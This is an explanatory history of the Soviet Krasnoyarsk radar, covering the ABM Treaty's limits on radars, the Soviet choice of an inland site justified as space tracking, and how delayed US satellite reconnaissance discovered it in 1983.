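# The Krasnoyarsk radar and the detection of cheating on the ABM Treaty

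## What did the ABM Treaty forbid, and how was compliance to be checked?

The Krasnoyarsk radar was a large Soviet radar station in Siberia. American analysts found it on satellite images in July 1983, half built and deep inside the country, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 forbade a radar of its kind. For six years the Soviet government said the station was for tracking satellites, which the treaty allowed anywhere. It admitted the violation in October 1989 and took the radar down. The case is a test of how far one state can check from outside whether another keeps a treaty, a question that proposals to limit the development of artificial intelligence have raised again.

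President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. It limited ABM systems, meaning interceptor missiles, their launchers and the radars that guide them against incoming nuclear warheads. The two governments accepted limits on their defences because each relied on being able to strike back after a nuclear attack. If one shielded its whole territory, the other would build more missiles and put more warheads on each to be sure of getting through. The first would then want more interceptors. Burr (2001), in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, quotes Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, telling members of Congress in June 1972 that a limit on defences "reduces the incentive for continuing deployment of offensive systems". The defences of the day were also weak. In a 1970 memorandum that Burr reproduces, CIA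 analysts noted that the Soviet Union had cut back its plans for defending Moscow, probably because it recognised that a determined attacker could saturate or exhaust the system.

The treaty therefore left each side only a token defence. Each could have two sites at least 1,300 kilometres apart, one around its capital and one around a field of intercontinental missiles, with no more than 100 launchers and 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut the two sites to one. According to *ABM Treaty*, a reference page of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Soviet Union kept its defence of Moscow, while the United States chose its missile field near Grand Forks, North Dakota, where the system was inactive from 1976. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in June 2002.

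A hundred interceptors could do little against thousands of warheads. The greater worry was breakout, in which one side would move from apparent compliance to a nationwide defence before the other could respond.

### Why radars mattered most

Intercepting a warhead requires a radar that can find it at great distance, track it closely enough to predict its path, and direct an interceptor to a point on that path, all within minutes. In 1972, the radars that could do this were huge fixed structures that took years to build. Interceptors are much smaller, and a factory can make them faster and store them. A government planning a breakout would therefore have to start building radars, in the open, years before it had a working defence. The treaty's rules on radars protected this warning time, the interval between detecting a violation and the moment it gives the violator a real advantage.

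American officials held this view before the treaty existed. A secret Department of Defense paper of October 1971, *Limitations on Modern ABM Radar Complexes*, records the position of the Secretary of Defense's office that the radar network was "the fundamental element in controlling the expansion, clandestine or legal, of ABM systems".

The argument became somewhat weaker as the technology changed. By 1979 the Soviet Union was testing a newer ABM system, one of whose radars could be built in months. A State Department paper in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) estimated that one complete site would take about half a year. The margin had shrunk, but a nationwide defence of that type would still have taken years to build.

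Older mechanical radars scan by turning a dish, while a large phased-array radar has a fixed face of many small antenna elements and steers its beam electronically. It can switch between many objects almost at once, which makes it well suited to missile defence. Such a radar can be used for early warning, which means detecting an incoming attack so that leaders can respond; for battle management, which means tracking warheads precisely enough to direct interceptors against them; or for space tracking, which means following satellites and debris in orbit.

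In practice these jobs overlap. *National Missile Defense and Early Warning Radars*, a Congressional Research Service report from 2000, gives figures for PAVE PAWS, an American early-warning radar of the late 1970s. Each antenna face is 22 metres across, emits 150 kilowatts on average, covers 120 degrees of the horizon and searches out to 5,000 kilometres. At 2,000 kilometres its beam is about 75 kilometres wide, and in tracking mode it cannot separate two objects whose distances from the radar differ by less than 150 metres. This resolution is good enough for attack warning but poor for picking out one warhead among many decoys.

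Even so, in 2000 the Clinton administration planned to upgrade these same radars for a limited national missile defence. They would find and follow incoming missiles early enough to launch the first interceptors, and a more accurate radar would do the precise tracking. The administration conceded that the upgraded radars could accurately track only a few warheads with simple decoys. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the radars already tracked space debris alongside their main work. A single radar could therefore fit two of the three descriptions and partly fit the third.

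### The rules on radars

Under Article I, the treaty's basic prohibition, neither party may deploy ABM systems to defend its territory or "provide a base for such a defense". The word "base" is broad. In the letter that submitted the treaty to Nixon, the Department of State (1972) gave the example of radars built for another purpose that could support a nationwide ABM system.

Article III limits where a party may place ABM radars. Within 150 kilometres of its capital, it may place them in up to six circular complexes, each no more than three kilometres across. Around a missile field, it may have two large phased-array radars and eighteen weaker ones. Article IV also allows ABM radars at agreed test ranges, and they are forbidden everywhere else. Article II counts ABM radars that are still under construction, so the limits apply before a radar is switched on, but the treaty has no equivalent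 clause for early-warning radars.

Early-warning radars are covered by Article VI(b), the rule at the centre of the Krasnoyarsk dispute. Each party undertakes not to deploy such radars in future "except at locations along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". Both countries wanted warning of an attack, so a complete ban was out of the question. But the American delegation had told its Soviet counterpart in July 1970 that the existing Soviet early-warning radars, which NATO called Hen House, had "a significant ABM potential", since they could track warheads at great distances. In July 1971 the United States proposed freezing such radars at those already working or under construction, but the treaty instead restricted where new ones could be placed and which way they could face.

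The official American summary that opens the Federation of American Scientists' online copy of the treaty, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, explains that an outward-facing radar on the border does not contribute to an effective defence of points in the interior. It sees warheads as they approach but loses them once they have passed over it, just when interceptors around an inland city or missile field would need guidance. A radar on the border is also exposed to attack, which is another reason not to build a defence around it. Both handicaps are smaller for the same radar if it is far inland and faces across the country's own territory.

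The last rule closes a gap. A government might build powerful phased-array radars for air defence, say, and turn them to missile defence later. The Department of State wrote that such radars, above a certain strength, have "an inherent capacity for ABM use" whatever their official job. The delegations dealt with this in Agreed Statement F, one of seven joint interpretations that they initialled on the day of signing and that appear in the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972). It measures a radar by its potential:

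potential = mean emitted power (in watts) × antenna area (in square metres)

The ceiling is three million watt-square metres, a value the parties took from the smaller of the two large American radars then being built near Grand Forks. An early-warning radar such as PAVE PAWS exceeds it many times over. Neither party may deploy a phased-array radar above the ceiling except as an ABM radar at a permitted site or test range, as an early-warning radar that complies with Article VI, "for the purposes of tracking objects in outer space", or for verifying compliance with treaties.

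That exemption for space tracking is the weak point, because a satellite photograph shows a radar's location, orientation and approximate antenna size, but not its purpose. Radars built for different purposes could have the same structure and antenna. A very powerful phased-array radar in the middle of a continent would violate Article VI if it were for early warning, and Article III if it were an ABM radar outside a permitted area. If it were for space tracking, the treaty would allow it regardless of its location, orientation or power.

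An earlier American proposal would have made this less of a problem. According to a Department of Defense summary, the US proposals of July 1971 would have required both parties to agree to any new phased-array radar for purposes other than missile defence if its potential exceeded one million watt-square metres. The builder would have had to explain the radar in advance, and building it without consent would have been a clear violation. The final text raised the ceiling to three million and replaced the consent requirement with a list of permitted purposes. Checking compliance therefore meant judging the builder's intent, whereas under the earlier proposal either side could have checked its own files for a record of consent.

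### Watching and asking

Article XII left the checking to "national technical means of verification". The treaty did not define this phrase, which refers to a state's own ways of monitoring another without entering its territory, such as satellite photography and signals interception. Each party could use these means in keeping with international law, and each promised not to interfere with the other's. For example, the Department of State said that neither party could disturb the other's satellite in orbit while it was checking compliance with the treaty.

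Each party also promises not to use "deliberate concealment measures" that impede such checking, but neither party has to change its current construction practices. A government that had always done a certain kind of work under a roof could keep doing so.

An agreement on offensive missiles that Nixon and Brezhnev signed the same day had the same clause, which soon caused friction. From 1973 the United States put prefabricated shelters of about 250 square metres over missile silos that it was modernising, saying they were to keep out the weather. The Soviet side objected that the shelters hid the work. According to the State Department's account in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing, the United States cut the shelters to about half their size in 1977 and gave them up in May 1979. American analysts saw a large net over a Soviet test silo in early 1977. The Soviet government denied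 that the agreement applied to it, but later removed the net. A radar with a face tens of metres across is far harder to hide than a silo, which is another reason why radars suited a treaty that had to be checked by satellite.

The treaty deliberately gave neither party the right to inspect the other's sites, including radar stations. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* notes that intensive research had gone into ways of verifying an agreement without access to the other side's territory. Sidney Graybeal, a former American official who testified at the 1979 hearing, explained that from about 1966 American planners had turned from limiting missiles to limiting launchers, because launchers were easier to monitor from a distance.

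A party that saw something it could not explain had to ask the other about it, and Article XIII created the Standing Consultative Commission for this purpose. There the two governments would consider questions of compliance "and related situations which may be considered ambiguous". The commission had an American half and a Soviet half, each under its own commissioner, and no neutral member to break a tie. Either party could supply information "on a voluntary basis", so it could also decline. The founding memorandum of December 1972 required at least two sessions a year, normally in Geneva, and let either commissioner call an extra one.

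The commission's rules kept its proceedings private unless both commissioners agreed to publish. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner in 1979, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that privacy had made the exchanges fairly candid, but admitted that it conflicted with the American preference for openness. Graybeal added that the two sides could clear up an ambiguous situation before outsiders concluded that the agreements were falling apart.

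There is some evidence for their view. In 1973 and 1974 American analysts observed what looked like a Soviet air-defence radar, part of the SA-5 anti-aircraft system, tracking ballistic missiles in flight. Article VI forbids testing air-defence equipment in this way. The United States raised the matter in the Commission. Soviet officials denied any such test, but the activity stopped soon afterwards, without their having to admit a violation. However, a government cannot abandon a radar station after years of work on it as quietly or easily as it can end a series of tests.

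The Commission had also dealt with Soviet questions about the purpose of American radars. In 1975 the Soviet side suggested that a new phased-array radar on Shemya Island, Alaska, was an ABM radar in a forbidden place. The United States used it for space tracking, early warning and treaty verification. In October 1978 the Soviet side asked whether the PAVE PAWS radars, then under construction in Massachusetts and California, might together with other large American radars form a base for a nationwide defence. The United States replied that they were for early warning, with space tracking as a secondary task, and supplied technical data, much of it already public. The Soviet side "took note" of the reply.

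Neither side visited the other's sites, and the American reply relied largely on a statement of purpose. That statement mattered less for PAVE PAWS, because Article VI allowed early-warning radars on the edge of the country, facing outward, in any case. A radar deep in the interior could not be defended by its location, so if its owner called it a space-tracking radar, its legality would depend entirely on whether that was true.

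## Why did the Soviet Union build a radar where the treaty forbade it?

Soviet planners wanted the Krasnoyarsk radar to close the last gap in their early-warning network, which lay to the northeast, towards the Pacific. The treaty allowed a radar for this purpose on the edge of the country, but they seem to have chosen an inland site because it was easier and cheaper to build on. Senior officers objected at the time that the inland site broke the treaty, and the General Staff was ready from the start to explain the radar as a space-tracking station.

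### The gap to the northeast

The Soviet Union began building early-warning radars in 1963 and 1964. The first two stood at Olenegorsk, on the Kola Peninsula in the northwest, and at Skrunda in Latvia (Podvig 2002, *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*). Their job was to detect missiles launched from American territory and from submarines in the Norwegian and North Seas. Others followed at Balkhash in Kazakhstan, Mishelevka near Irkutsk in southern Siberia, Sevastopol in Crimea and Mukachevo in western Ukraine. By January 1979 the radars at all six sites were working. They belonged to the Hen House family, which had worried American negotiators in 1970.

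The early radars had probably served mainly to alert Moscow's missile defence. In 1972 Soviet designers planned a more ambitious system to give the leadership enough warning to launch its own missiles before the attacking ones landed. Satellites would detect launches almost at once, and radars would then measure the missiles' paths and the size of the attack. But the first satellites watched only the missile fields on American soil. Their designers deliberately left out submarine launches, which they did not consider a serious threat on their own. The country therefore depended on its radars to detect missiles fired from the oceans.

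The plan also led to a much more powerful radar, the Daryal. It has a transmitting antenna of 30 by 40 metres and a receiving antenna of 80 by 80 metres, in separate buildings about a kilometre apart, and it covers about 110 degrees of the horizon. In *Зона ответственности* ("Zone of Responsibility"), a collection of memoirs by officers who ran the network (Поздеев, 2019), Major General Viktor Panchenko writes that the Daryal had over a hundred times the peak power of the radars before it and could detect warheads up to 6,000 kilometres away. It contained more than 300,000 electronic units, compared with about 25,000 in the older type. In 1975 the government ordered the first two, at Pechora in the Russian north and Gabala in Azerbaijan.

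In September 1979 the Soviet Union approved the next stage of radar construction. According to Podvig, this included improved Daryal radars at Balkhash and Mishelevka, and another at a new site near Yeniseysk, a town in the Krasnoyarsk region. The Pechora radar faces almost due north, while the antennas at Mishelevka cover directions from east-northeast to south. The new radar would face about 40 degrees east of north, by Podvig's estimate, and cover the approach between those two sectors.

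Colonel General Yuri Votintsev commanded the missile-defence and space-defence troops, which also ran the early-warning radars, from 1967 to 1986. In a 1993 memoir that Поздеев reprints, he recalls that his staff expected American submarines to operate off the west coast of the United States, where their Trident missiles could reach the whole of the Soviet Union. Votintsev says events later confirmed this forecast.

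### How the site was chosen

The Air Defence Forces' research institute modelled possible locations and proposed Norilsk, in the far north, or Yakutsk, in the northeast. Norilsk fitted the treaty better, since Yakutsk is several hundred kilometres from the nearest sea. Both cities stand on permafrost, which makes it difficult and expensive to lay foundations for any large heated building.

Yakutsk dropped out because it did not have enough electricity. Colonel General V. M. Smirnov, who later held Votintsev's command, writes that the network's large installations each drew between 2 and 40 megawatts. At Norilsk, the managers of the mining and smelting works promised to help with construction, but building materials and equipment would have had to travel there by a roundabout sea route, which raised the cost.

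Michael Krepon, an American arms control specialist, gives a bleaker account of Norilsk in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019). He draws on *The Big Five* (1995) by Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, two former Soviet experts who had worked on arms control negotiations. Krepon writes that the weather would have been brutal for builders and that there was no infrastructure to support them. This is probably too strong, given the offer from the smelting works, but in both accounts Norilsk was the expensive choice. Yeniseysk was much closer to the railways and power supplies of industrial Siberia.

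An inland site also had a technical advantage. A fixed antenna's field of view widens with distance, so a radar far inland can cover a longer stretch of coast than one on the shore. *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk*, a 1987 editorial in the Los Angeles Times, pointed out that two smaller radars elsewhere could have done the same job legally, but the planners may well have preferred to pay for only one.

What they gave up was some attack warning. Because the Earth curves, a radar cannot see low objects far away. If R is the Earth's radius (6,371 kilometres) and d the distance along the ground, with the angle d/R in radians, the lowest visible height is roughly

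h = R × (1/cos(d/R) − 1)

Votintsev puts the sea border about 3,000 kilometres from Yeniseysk. At that distance, the radar could see only objects above about 780 kilometres. It would not detect a missile that crossed the coast below that height until the missile had flown further inland. A radar on the coast would have detected it sooner.

Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff, considered the choice of site several times. Votintsev, who thought him cultured and sensible, was astonished when he rejected Norilsk and insisted on Yeniseysk. General N. F. Shestopalov, the deputy defence minister responsible for construction, supported Ogarkov. Votintsev gives no dates, but the dispute probably took place between January 1977, when Ogarkov took office, and September 1979, when the plan already named Yeniseysk.

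Savel'yev and Detinov, quoted by Arms Control Wonk, say that the General Staff and Dmitri Ustinov, the defence minister, had the decisive influence on the choice of site. They write, "The economic rationale proved the determining factor in making this choice."

### Who knew, and when the explanation was ready

Votintsev's staff immediately saw the legal problem with Yeniseysk, which the Ministry of Radio Industry had mentioned in its draft, and rejected the site as a gross breach of the treaty. The nearest border, with Mongolia, was about 750 kilometres away, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989), and the radar would face away from that border, across some 4,000 kilometres of Soviet territory.

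General Staff officers answered the treaty objection by arguing that the station could count as a satellite-detection site, and it became OS-3, the third in an existing series. The label had some basis. The Soviet Union had put its first space-tracking radars in Siberia and Kazakhstan in the 1960s, where they formed a barrier 5,000 kilometres long, and had later added early-warning radars at the same sites. The 1972 plan also gave early-warning radars the job of following satellites.

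Podvig accepts that the Krasnoyarsk radar would certainly have tracked objects in space. But it was the same type as the early-warning radars at Pechora and Gabala, and he concludes that it should have counted as one of them. The General Staff was relying on the treaty's exemption for space-tracking radars to cover a station whose main job was early warning.

According to Votintsev, the officers used the satellite argument to get the site approved years before American analysts found the radar, so Soviet diplomats did not improvise it when the United States complained. The officers probably assumed that American satellites would see the station eventually, and planned to dispute its purpose instead of hiding it.

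The air-defence command kept objecting. Votintsev writes that Ustinov eventually told a large meeting that anyone in the Air Defence Forces who spoke against Yeniseysk again would lose his post. So the defence minister, the General Staff and the command that would operate the radar all knew of the objection. Votintsev does not say whether anyone told Brezhnev or the Foreign Ministry. In October 1989 the Los Angeles Times quoted a complaint that "we should have become interested in who made the decision", which suggests that few people outside the military had known.

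Savel'yev and Detinov write that nobody at the time could have imagined such serious political complications. If they mean that nobody saw the violation, their claim is hard to reconcile with Votintsev's account. The claim is more believable about Ustinov and Ogarkov, who had heard the legal objection but may have underestimated the political consequences.

### Economy, missile defence or a test of resolve?

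The economic explanation has the best support, because it comes from people inside the Soviet system. Votintsev, who had lost the argument over the site, and Savel'yev and Detinov, who came from the arms control side, agree about who made the decision and that cost was important. But their accounts are recollections from the 1990s rather than records of the meetings. Votintsev also had an interest in showing that he had opposed an expensive mistake, and he gives no figure for the saving. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the American Secretary of State in September 1989 that the reasons had been convenience and cost, but by then this was also the least damaging explanation he could give.

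Katayev (1986), an arms control specialist on the Communist Party's Central Committee staff, confirmed the radar's purpose in an internal note of December 1986, before the Soviet admission. He wrote that its antenna faced inward to cover the northeastern direction of missile attack, contrary to Article VI(b). He did not explain in the note why the General Staff had preferred Yeniseysk to Norilsk.

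Ustinov's threat suggests that he gave the treaty little weight once the military had made up its mind. But if the General Staff had been wholly indifferent to the treaty, it would not have needed to claim that the radar was for tracking satellites. The officers seem to have let the treaty limit what they admitted to building much more than what they built.

Many Americans suspected something worse, that the radar was a first step towards a nationwide missile defence. In 1985 the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* described it as a possible "battle manager" for such a system, and another newspaper article that year, *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, reported that its location and direction pointed to one. Other American analysts connected the radar with early warning. The subtitle of the CIA's *The Krasnoyarsk Radar* (May 1986) refers to closing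 the final gap in coverage.

The suspicion had some basis in earlier Soviet plans. Podvig notes that the Soviet Union worked on a national missile defence until 1967 and considered several schemes to protect its missile fields between 1968 and 1970. In 1968 Votintsev chaired a commission that reviewed Avrora, a proposed defence of the whole country. But these projects predated the treaty, and the accounts of the Yeniseysk decision don't connect it to them.

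The strongest argument against this reading comes from Votintsev, who commanded the missile-defence troops and would have been responsible for any nationwide system. Yet he describes the radar purely as part of the early-warning network, and he fought against the site. The early-warning and missile-defence radars had also developed separately, with different computers and coordinate systems. Just exchanging data between the two command posts took up about 30 per cent of their computers' memory and speed.

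Other Soviet testimony against the view that the radar was built for missile defence is weaker. General Vladimir Strelnikov, who commanded the early-warning division, recalls in Pozdeev's collection that when some scientists tried to present early warning as the information-gathering part of missile defence, Marshal Pavel Batitsky, the head of the Air Defence Forces, sharply rejected the idea. Six senior officials also denied that the Soviet Union was building the foundation of a territorial defence in an internal paper of November 1987, *Considerations On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, but they were defending the official line on other disputes as well. None of this rules out that someone on the General Staff saw missile defence as an additional use for the radar.

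The American physicist Michael Lewis proposed a more limited version in *Krasnoyarsk radar*, published in The Christian Science Monitor in April 1985. About 75 per cent of the Soviet strategic arsenal was on land-based missiles, and the accurate Trident D-5 missiles that the United States was developing would threaten most of them. Lewis suggested that Moscow was building the slowest part of a defence for its missile fields first and could add interceptors later. He thought it might also stop work shortly before completion and trade the radar for limits on Trident. He inferred this from Soviet interests, without a Soviet source. He also allowed that the radar might just give enough warning to launch the missiles before American warheads arrived, an ordinary use of an early-warning radar.

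The idea that Moscow wanted to test American resolve has even less support. It appeals mainly because the breach was so open, which puzzled Lewis too. But the Soviet participants describe an argument over money, transport and law, and don't mention provoking Washington. A deliberate provocation would also have put SALT II, a new treaty on offensive missiles, at risk. Brezhnev and President Jimmy Carter had signed it in June 1979, and the Senate had yet to approve it when the Soviet government adopted the radar plan that September.

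### Was the gap worth closing?

Podvig judges that the missing coverage did not matter much. He points out that the only American missiles able to exploit the gap in the network Russia inherited were Trident C-4s on submarines in the Pacific. These missiles could not destroy hardened targets such as missile silos, so they were very unlikely to be used in a disarming first strike. The network's main task was to detect a massive attack, and it could do that without a radar in the northeast.

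The planners of 1979 had some reason to see it differently. They were building for decades ahead, and Votintsev's staff were already thinking about the D-5, the successor to the C-4, which would be accurate enough for such a strike. Yet the Soviet government did not treat the Pacific as urgent in its other programmes. In the month it approved the radar plan, it also ordered new satellites that could detect launches at sea. The Pacific satellites needed a control station in the Far East, but the station never had high priority and was reportedly finished only in 1998. By 2002 no satellites had taken up the Pacific positions.

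Yeniseysk remained an attractive site for a radar after the ABM Treaty ended. Russia began building a new early-warning radar there in the 2010s and put it on combat duty in December 2017.

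## How did American satellites find the radar, and why not until 1983?

American analysts first saw the Krasnoyarsk radar in July 1983, probably about two years after work on it began. Nothing suggests that the builders tried to hide it. But the satellites that could search whole regions flew rarely in those years, cloud and short winter days made Siberia hard to photograph, and such a site takes a long time to become recognisable from above.

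### What the images showed

The fullest public account of the discovery is *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR*, a secret report from January 1984 that the CIA later released with parts blacked out. The National Photographic Interpretation Center, the Washington office that studied satellite pictures, produced the report.

In the first image, cloud covered the receiver, one of the station's two main buildings. The transmitter, a C-shaped building 37 metres high, was visible. Its frame was complete, but parts of the walls and roof were still open. Workers had stacked the antenna modules, the blocks that make up the radar's face, to about three-quarters of their final height.

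The analysts already knew four radars of this type, at Pechora, Gabala, Mishelevka and Sary-Shagan (the missile test range near Lake Balkhash), which is presumably why they could identify a fifth from one half-finished building. The next image showed the receiver, 840 metres from the transmitter. It was 95 metres long and would probably be 86 metres high, the same as at the other sites.

The report's chronology has six entries:

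| Entry | Transmitter | Receiver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Frame complete, some wall and roof panels missing; modules up to three-quarters of the face | Under cloud |
| 2 | Modules up to the top of the face; supports to hold them going in | Frame about 90 per cent complete; steel beams for the receiving modules going up the face |
| 3 | Supports still going in; wall and roof panels going on | Frame complete to within one storey of the top |
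| 4 | Supports complete, with a beam across the top to lock them in place | Work continuing on the top floor |
| 5 | Nothing new recorded | Steel beams complete |
| 6 | Weatherproof panels going on over the top edge of the modules | Roof going on; side walls in place, back still open |

Censors removed the dates of the images, so the speed of the work between them is unknown. The analysts identified the site in July and finished their report in January, so the images all fall within about half a year. In that time the analysts saw the builders fill the transmitter's face and enclose most of the receiver. They also judged from the tilt of the antennas that the radar was for early warning.

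### Dating the start of work

The analysts seem to have had no picture of the site as bare ground, so they estimated its age from two radars whose construction they had followed. The transmitter at Pechora had reached the same stage in March 1977, about two and a half years after work began there. The one at Sary-Shagan had reached it in September 1982, about two years after the first scarring of the ground. This gave an age of two to two and a half years. The lower figure may be better, because the Sary-Shagan transmitter is 37 metres high, the same as Krasnoyarsk's, while Pechora's is 56.

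The receivers are the same size at all three sites, but comparing them suggested a later start than comparing the transmitters did. Pechora's receiver had taken 15 to 21 months to reach the stage seen at Krasnoyarsk, and Sary-Shagan's had taken about a year. The analysts reasoned that if the builders had started both Krasnoyarsk buildings together, the receiver was 6 to 12 months behind the pace of the other two. The builders may equally have started the receiver later. In either case, the transmitter is the better guide to when the project began.

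The estimated start date is somewhat uncertain. The analysts applied their estimate to the first image, which puts the start of work in the first half of 1981. But their comparison used the transmitter's condition in the latest images, taken some months later, which would move the start to the second half of that year. Either date fits the Soviet plan of September 1979, which ordered the radar. Almost four years passed between that order and the radar's discovery.

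The report also estimated that the radar "could be externally complete by 1986", but gives no basis for the date. The station was already getting its roof, and the estimate probably allowed two more years because work on the receiver was slow. The receiver's back wall was open, and the chronology records no receiving modules on its face. The station also needed a power substation and cooling plants, and then its electronics. By 1985 American officials expected the radar to start operating in 1988, about five years after its discovery, according to *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*.

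### Searching and looking closely

American photographic satellites of the time had different jobs, and the KH-9, code-named HEXAGON, was the search satellite. Its purpose was "wide-area searches of denied territory", according to *More Declassified History* from the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which ran the country's spy satellites. Each sweep of its cameras covered a strip about 500 kilometres long, the distance from Washington to Columbus, Ohio, according to *Above Top Secret*, The Space Review's history of the last HEXAGON flight. The pictures were still sharp enough for interpreters to count and identify tanks, so they could easily have spotted a building 86 metres high if the camera had a clear view of it.

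HEXAGON recorded its pictures on film, which came back to Earth in four capsules. The Space Review's *The flight of the Big Bird (part 4)* describes how aircraft caught the capsules in mid-air over the Pacific and how the film then travelled through Hawaii and California to a Kodak plant in Rochester, New York, for developing. Copies went to interpreters in Washington, who examined the highest-priority targets first, such as rocket test centres and the nuclear testing ground, and then the rest. In good weather, one mission could usually photograph the entire Soviet Union.

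The KH-11, code-named KENNEN, took pictures electronically and sent them through a relay satellite, so analysts could see them in about an hour. The NRO had flown it since December 1976. Each picture was a single frame or narrow strip, so the satellite was suited to watching places already chosen. As budgets tightened in the late 1970s, some officials argued that KENNEN could take over searching as well. A former NRO official told The Space Review that KENNEN "couldn't do the HEX mission", but that the government could not afford both satellites.

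The identity of the satellite that found the Krasnoyarsk radar is still classified, and the released version of the January 1984 report does not name it. There is some evidence that it was a HEXAGON. In August 1983 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, published *Soviet SALT Cheating*, which attributed the pictures to a satellite on "a routine sweep of the eastern Soviet Union". But the paper relied at least partly on a newspaper column, and its author may have had no first-hand knowledge of the satellite.

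A HEXAGON satellite launched in June 1983 could have found the radar, but it had little time, because the news had leaked by 27 July. Film could take anywhere from a few days to several weeks to reach the interpreters, according to *Live, it's the Big Bird!* in The Space Review. The mission lasted 275 days, so if its four capsules had come down at equal intervals, the first would have landed in late August, too late for the discovery. Controllers would have had to send one back early. Otherwise the first picture came from a KENNEN satellite, perhaps by luck while it was photographing something else.

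### Why it took two years

The shortage of search flights is the best-documented cause of the delay. The NRO launched HEXAGON satellites in June 1980, May 1982 and June 1983. The first stayed up for 261 days, until early March 1981, and the second for 208 days, until early December 1982. The United States therefore had a HEXAGON in orbit for only about a quarter of the 27 months between March 1981 and June 1983, a period that covers most or all of the work at Krasnoyarsk before the radar's discovery.

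The NRO flew one other search mission, in January 1982, using a stored close-look satellite that engineers had adapted a decade earlier to fly higher and photograph wider areas. Something went wrong, and the film may never have been recovered. According to The Space Review, this probably had no effect on the overall programme, because HEXAGON was returning so much material. But no HEXAGON had been in orbit for ten months, so the loss may have mattered more for detecting a building site that had opened in 1981.

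When the treaty was still being prepared, American officials had expected to search much more often. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* describes planning in 1969 for an average of four HEXAGON missions a year, or six in the worst case. The two extra missions were for finding mobile ABM systems in built-up areas, so they might not have covered a forest in Siberia. Some NRO officers already thought the negotiators expected too much of satellites, and one wrote of the need to "temper the optimism".

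Counting missions exaggerates the decline, because each flight lasted much longer by the 1980s. According to an NRO history, the first HEXAGONs were built for 30 days in orbit, and later ones worked for as long as 270. The amount of film is a fairer measure, since each mission's load rose only from 200,000 to 300,000 feet. Four missions a year with the original load would have used 800,000 feet a year. The three missions launched from 1980 to 1983 carried at most 900,000 feet in total, or 225,000 a year.

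The NRO had made this choice deliberately. HEXAGON was expensive and due for retirement, and the office spread out the launches of the few satellites it had left. Its analysts judged that the wider coverage from a long mission was worth more than getting the film back quickly.

Yet the 1982 mission should have had a chance of finding the radar. It was in orbit from May to December, through the best light of the year, when work at the site was probably about a year old. Either it failed to get a clear picture, or the interpreters had one and did not recognise what it showed. The first explanation fits the January 1984 report better. The report describes the radar as already in the middle of construction "when first imaged". With an earlier picture from the files, analysts could have narrowed down when work began, as they had at Sary-Shagan.

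Cloud is an obvious possible reason for the delay, since it hid the receiver even in the picture that revealed the radar. HEXAGON's controllers used weather satellites to avoid wasting film on cloud. This raised the share of clear pictures, but it may also have led them to leave the camera off over places with a poor forecast.

The Los Angeles Times exaggerated in 1985 when it also blamed "the long Arctic night over Siberia". A 1983 CIA survey of Soviet missile-defence sites, *Moscow ABM System and Related RDT&E and Missile Early Warning Facilities*, puts the radar at 57°52′ north, about the latitude of northern Scotland and well south of the Arctic Circle. At midwinter the sun is up there for a little over six hours and reaches about nine degrees above the horizon. Low light and long shadows would have made photography difficult for a few months each year, but winter cannot explain why the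 radar went unnoticed for two summers. No HEXAGON was flying in the first of those summers, 1981.

Simple arithmetic shows how cloud and a shortage of flights compound each other. Let p be the probability that one attempt to photograph the site gives a clear view. If the attempts are independent, the probability of missing the site n times in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 0.3. The chance of missing the site on all of twelve attempts is then 0.7¹², or about 1.4 per cent. With only four attempts, it rises to 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent. The true figure would be higher still, because cloudy days come in runs, and several attempts in the same cloudy fortnight are little better than one.

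The formula also shows why the KENNENs helped so little. If nobody orders photographs of a place, p is practically zero, and years of daily passes overhead don't improve the odds. The Los Angeles Times described the radar as near important missile bases, which the close-look satellites must have photographed often. But a narrow frame centred on a missile silo would not have included a building site some distance away.

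Nobody seems to have had a reason to photograph Yeniseysk. American analysts could see that Soviet early-warning coverage had a gap to the northeast, but anyone who expected Moscow to close it without violating the treaty would have looked along the Pacific and Arctic coasts. This part of the explanation is a reasonable guess, because no released document describes where they looked.

Other kinds of intelligence could not easily replace the missing photographs. The United States had satellites that picked up radar signals, but an unfinished radar sends out none. An NRO contractor had concluded in a 1970 study, described in The Space Review, that photographic satellites would be the first to detect new ABM construction.

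Even good photographs might not have led to a much earlier discovery. At Pushkino, just north of Moscow, the Soviet Union was building a large radar for the city's permitted missile defence. According to the CIA survey, workers were clearing the ground by May 1978. Although the site was near the most closely watched city in the country, analysts could not tell what it was for until July 1980, when construction had gone far enough.

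Pechora is the better comparison because its radar was the same type and was also in a remote region. Work began in 1974, and the CIA's *New Phased-Array Radar at Pechora* (1976) reported it to senior officials that September. By then analysts had images from February, which showed the large antenna at an early stage, and from August, when it looked nearly complete. Identification took up to two years even though HEXAGON satellites were flying about twice a year in the mid-1970s.

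By this standard, the Krasnoyarsk radar went unnoticed for perhaps six months to a year longer than a similar radar built lawfully a few years earlier. Cloud and the shortage of search flights are enough to explain the extra delay. Most of the remaining time was probably unavoidable with photographs alone, because a radar station in the early stages of construction looks much like any other large building.

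### How the find reached the press

The secret lasted less than a month. On 27 July 1983 the New York Post published a column by Rowland Evans and Robert Novak headlined "New Soviet Radar Violates SALT Pact". The ABM Treaty had come out of the SALT arms talks. Manfred Hamm cited the column in the Heritage Foundation paper of 5 August, in which he gave the transmitter building's approximate length and width and complained that the Reagan administration had been "strangely silent".

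On 12 August Senator Steve Symms wrote to President Ronald Reagan that the latest reports suggested a "clear-cut, overt violation" of the treaty. Four days later the Wall Street Journal editorial *Soviet ABM Breakout* (1983) quoted the letter, named the site as Abalakovo, and reported that the radar had apparently been under construction for two years.

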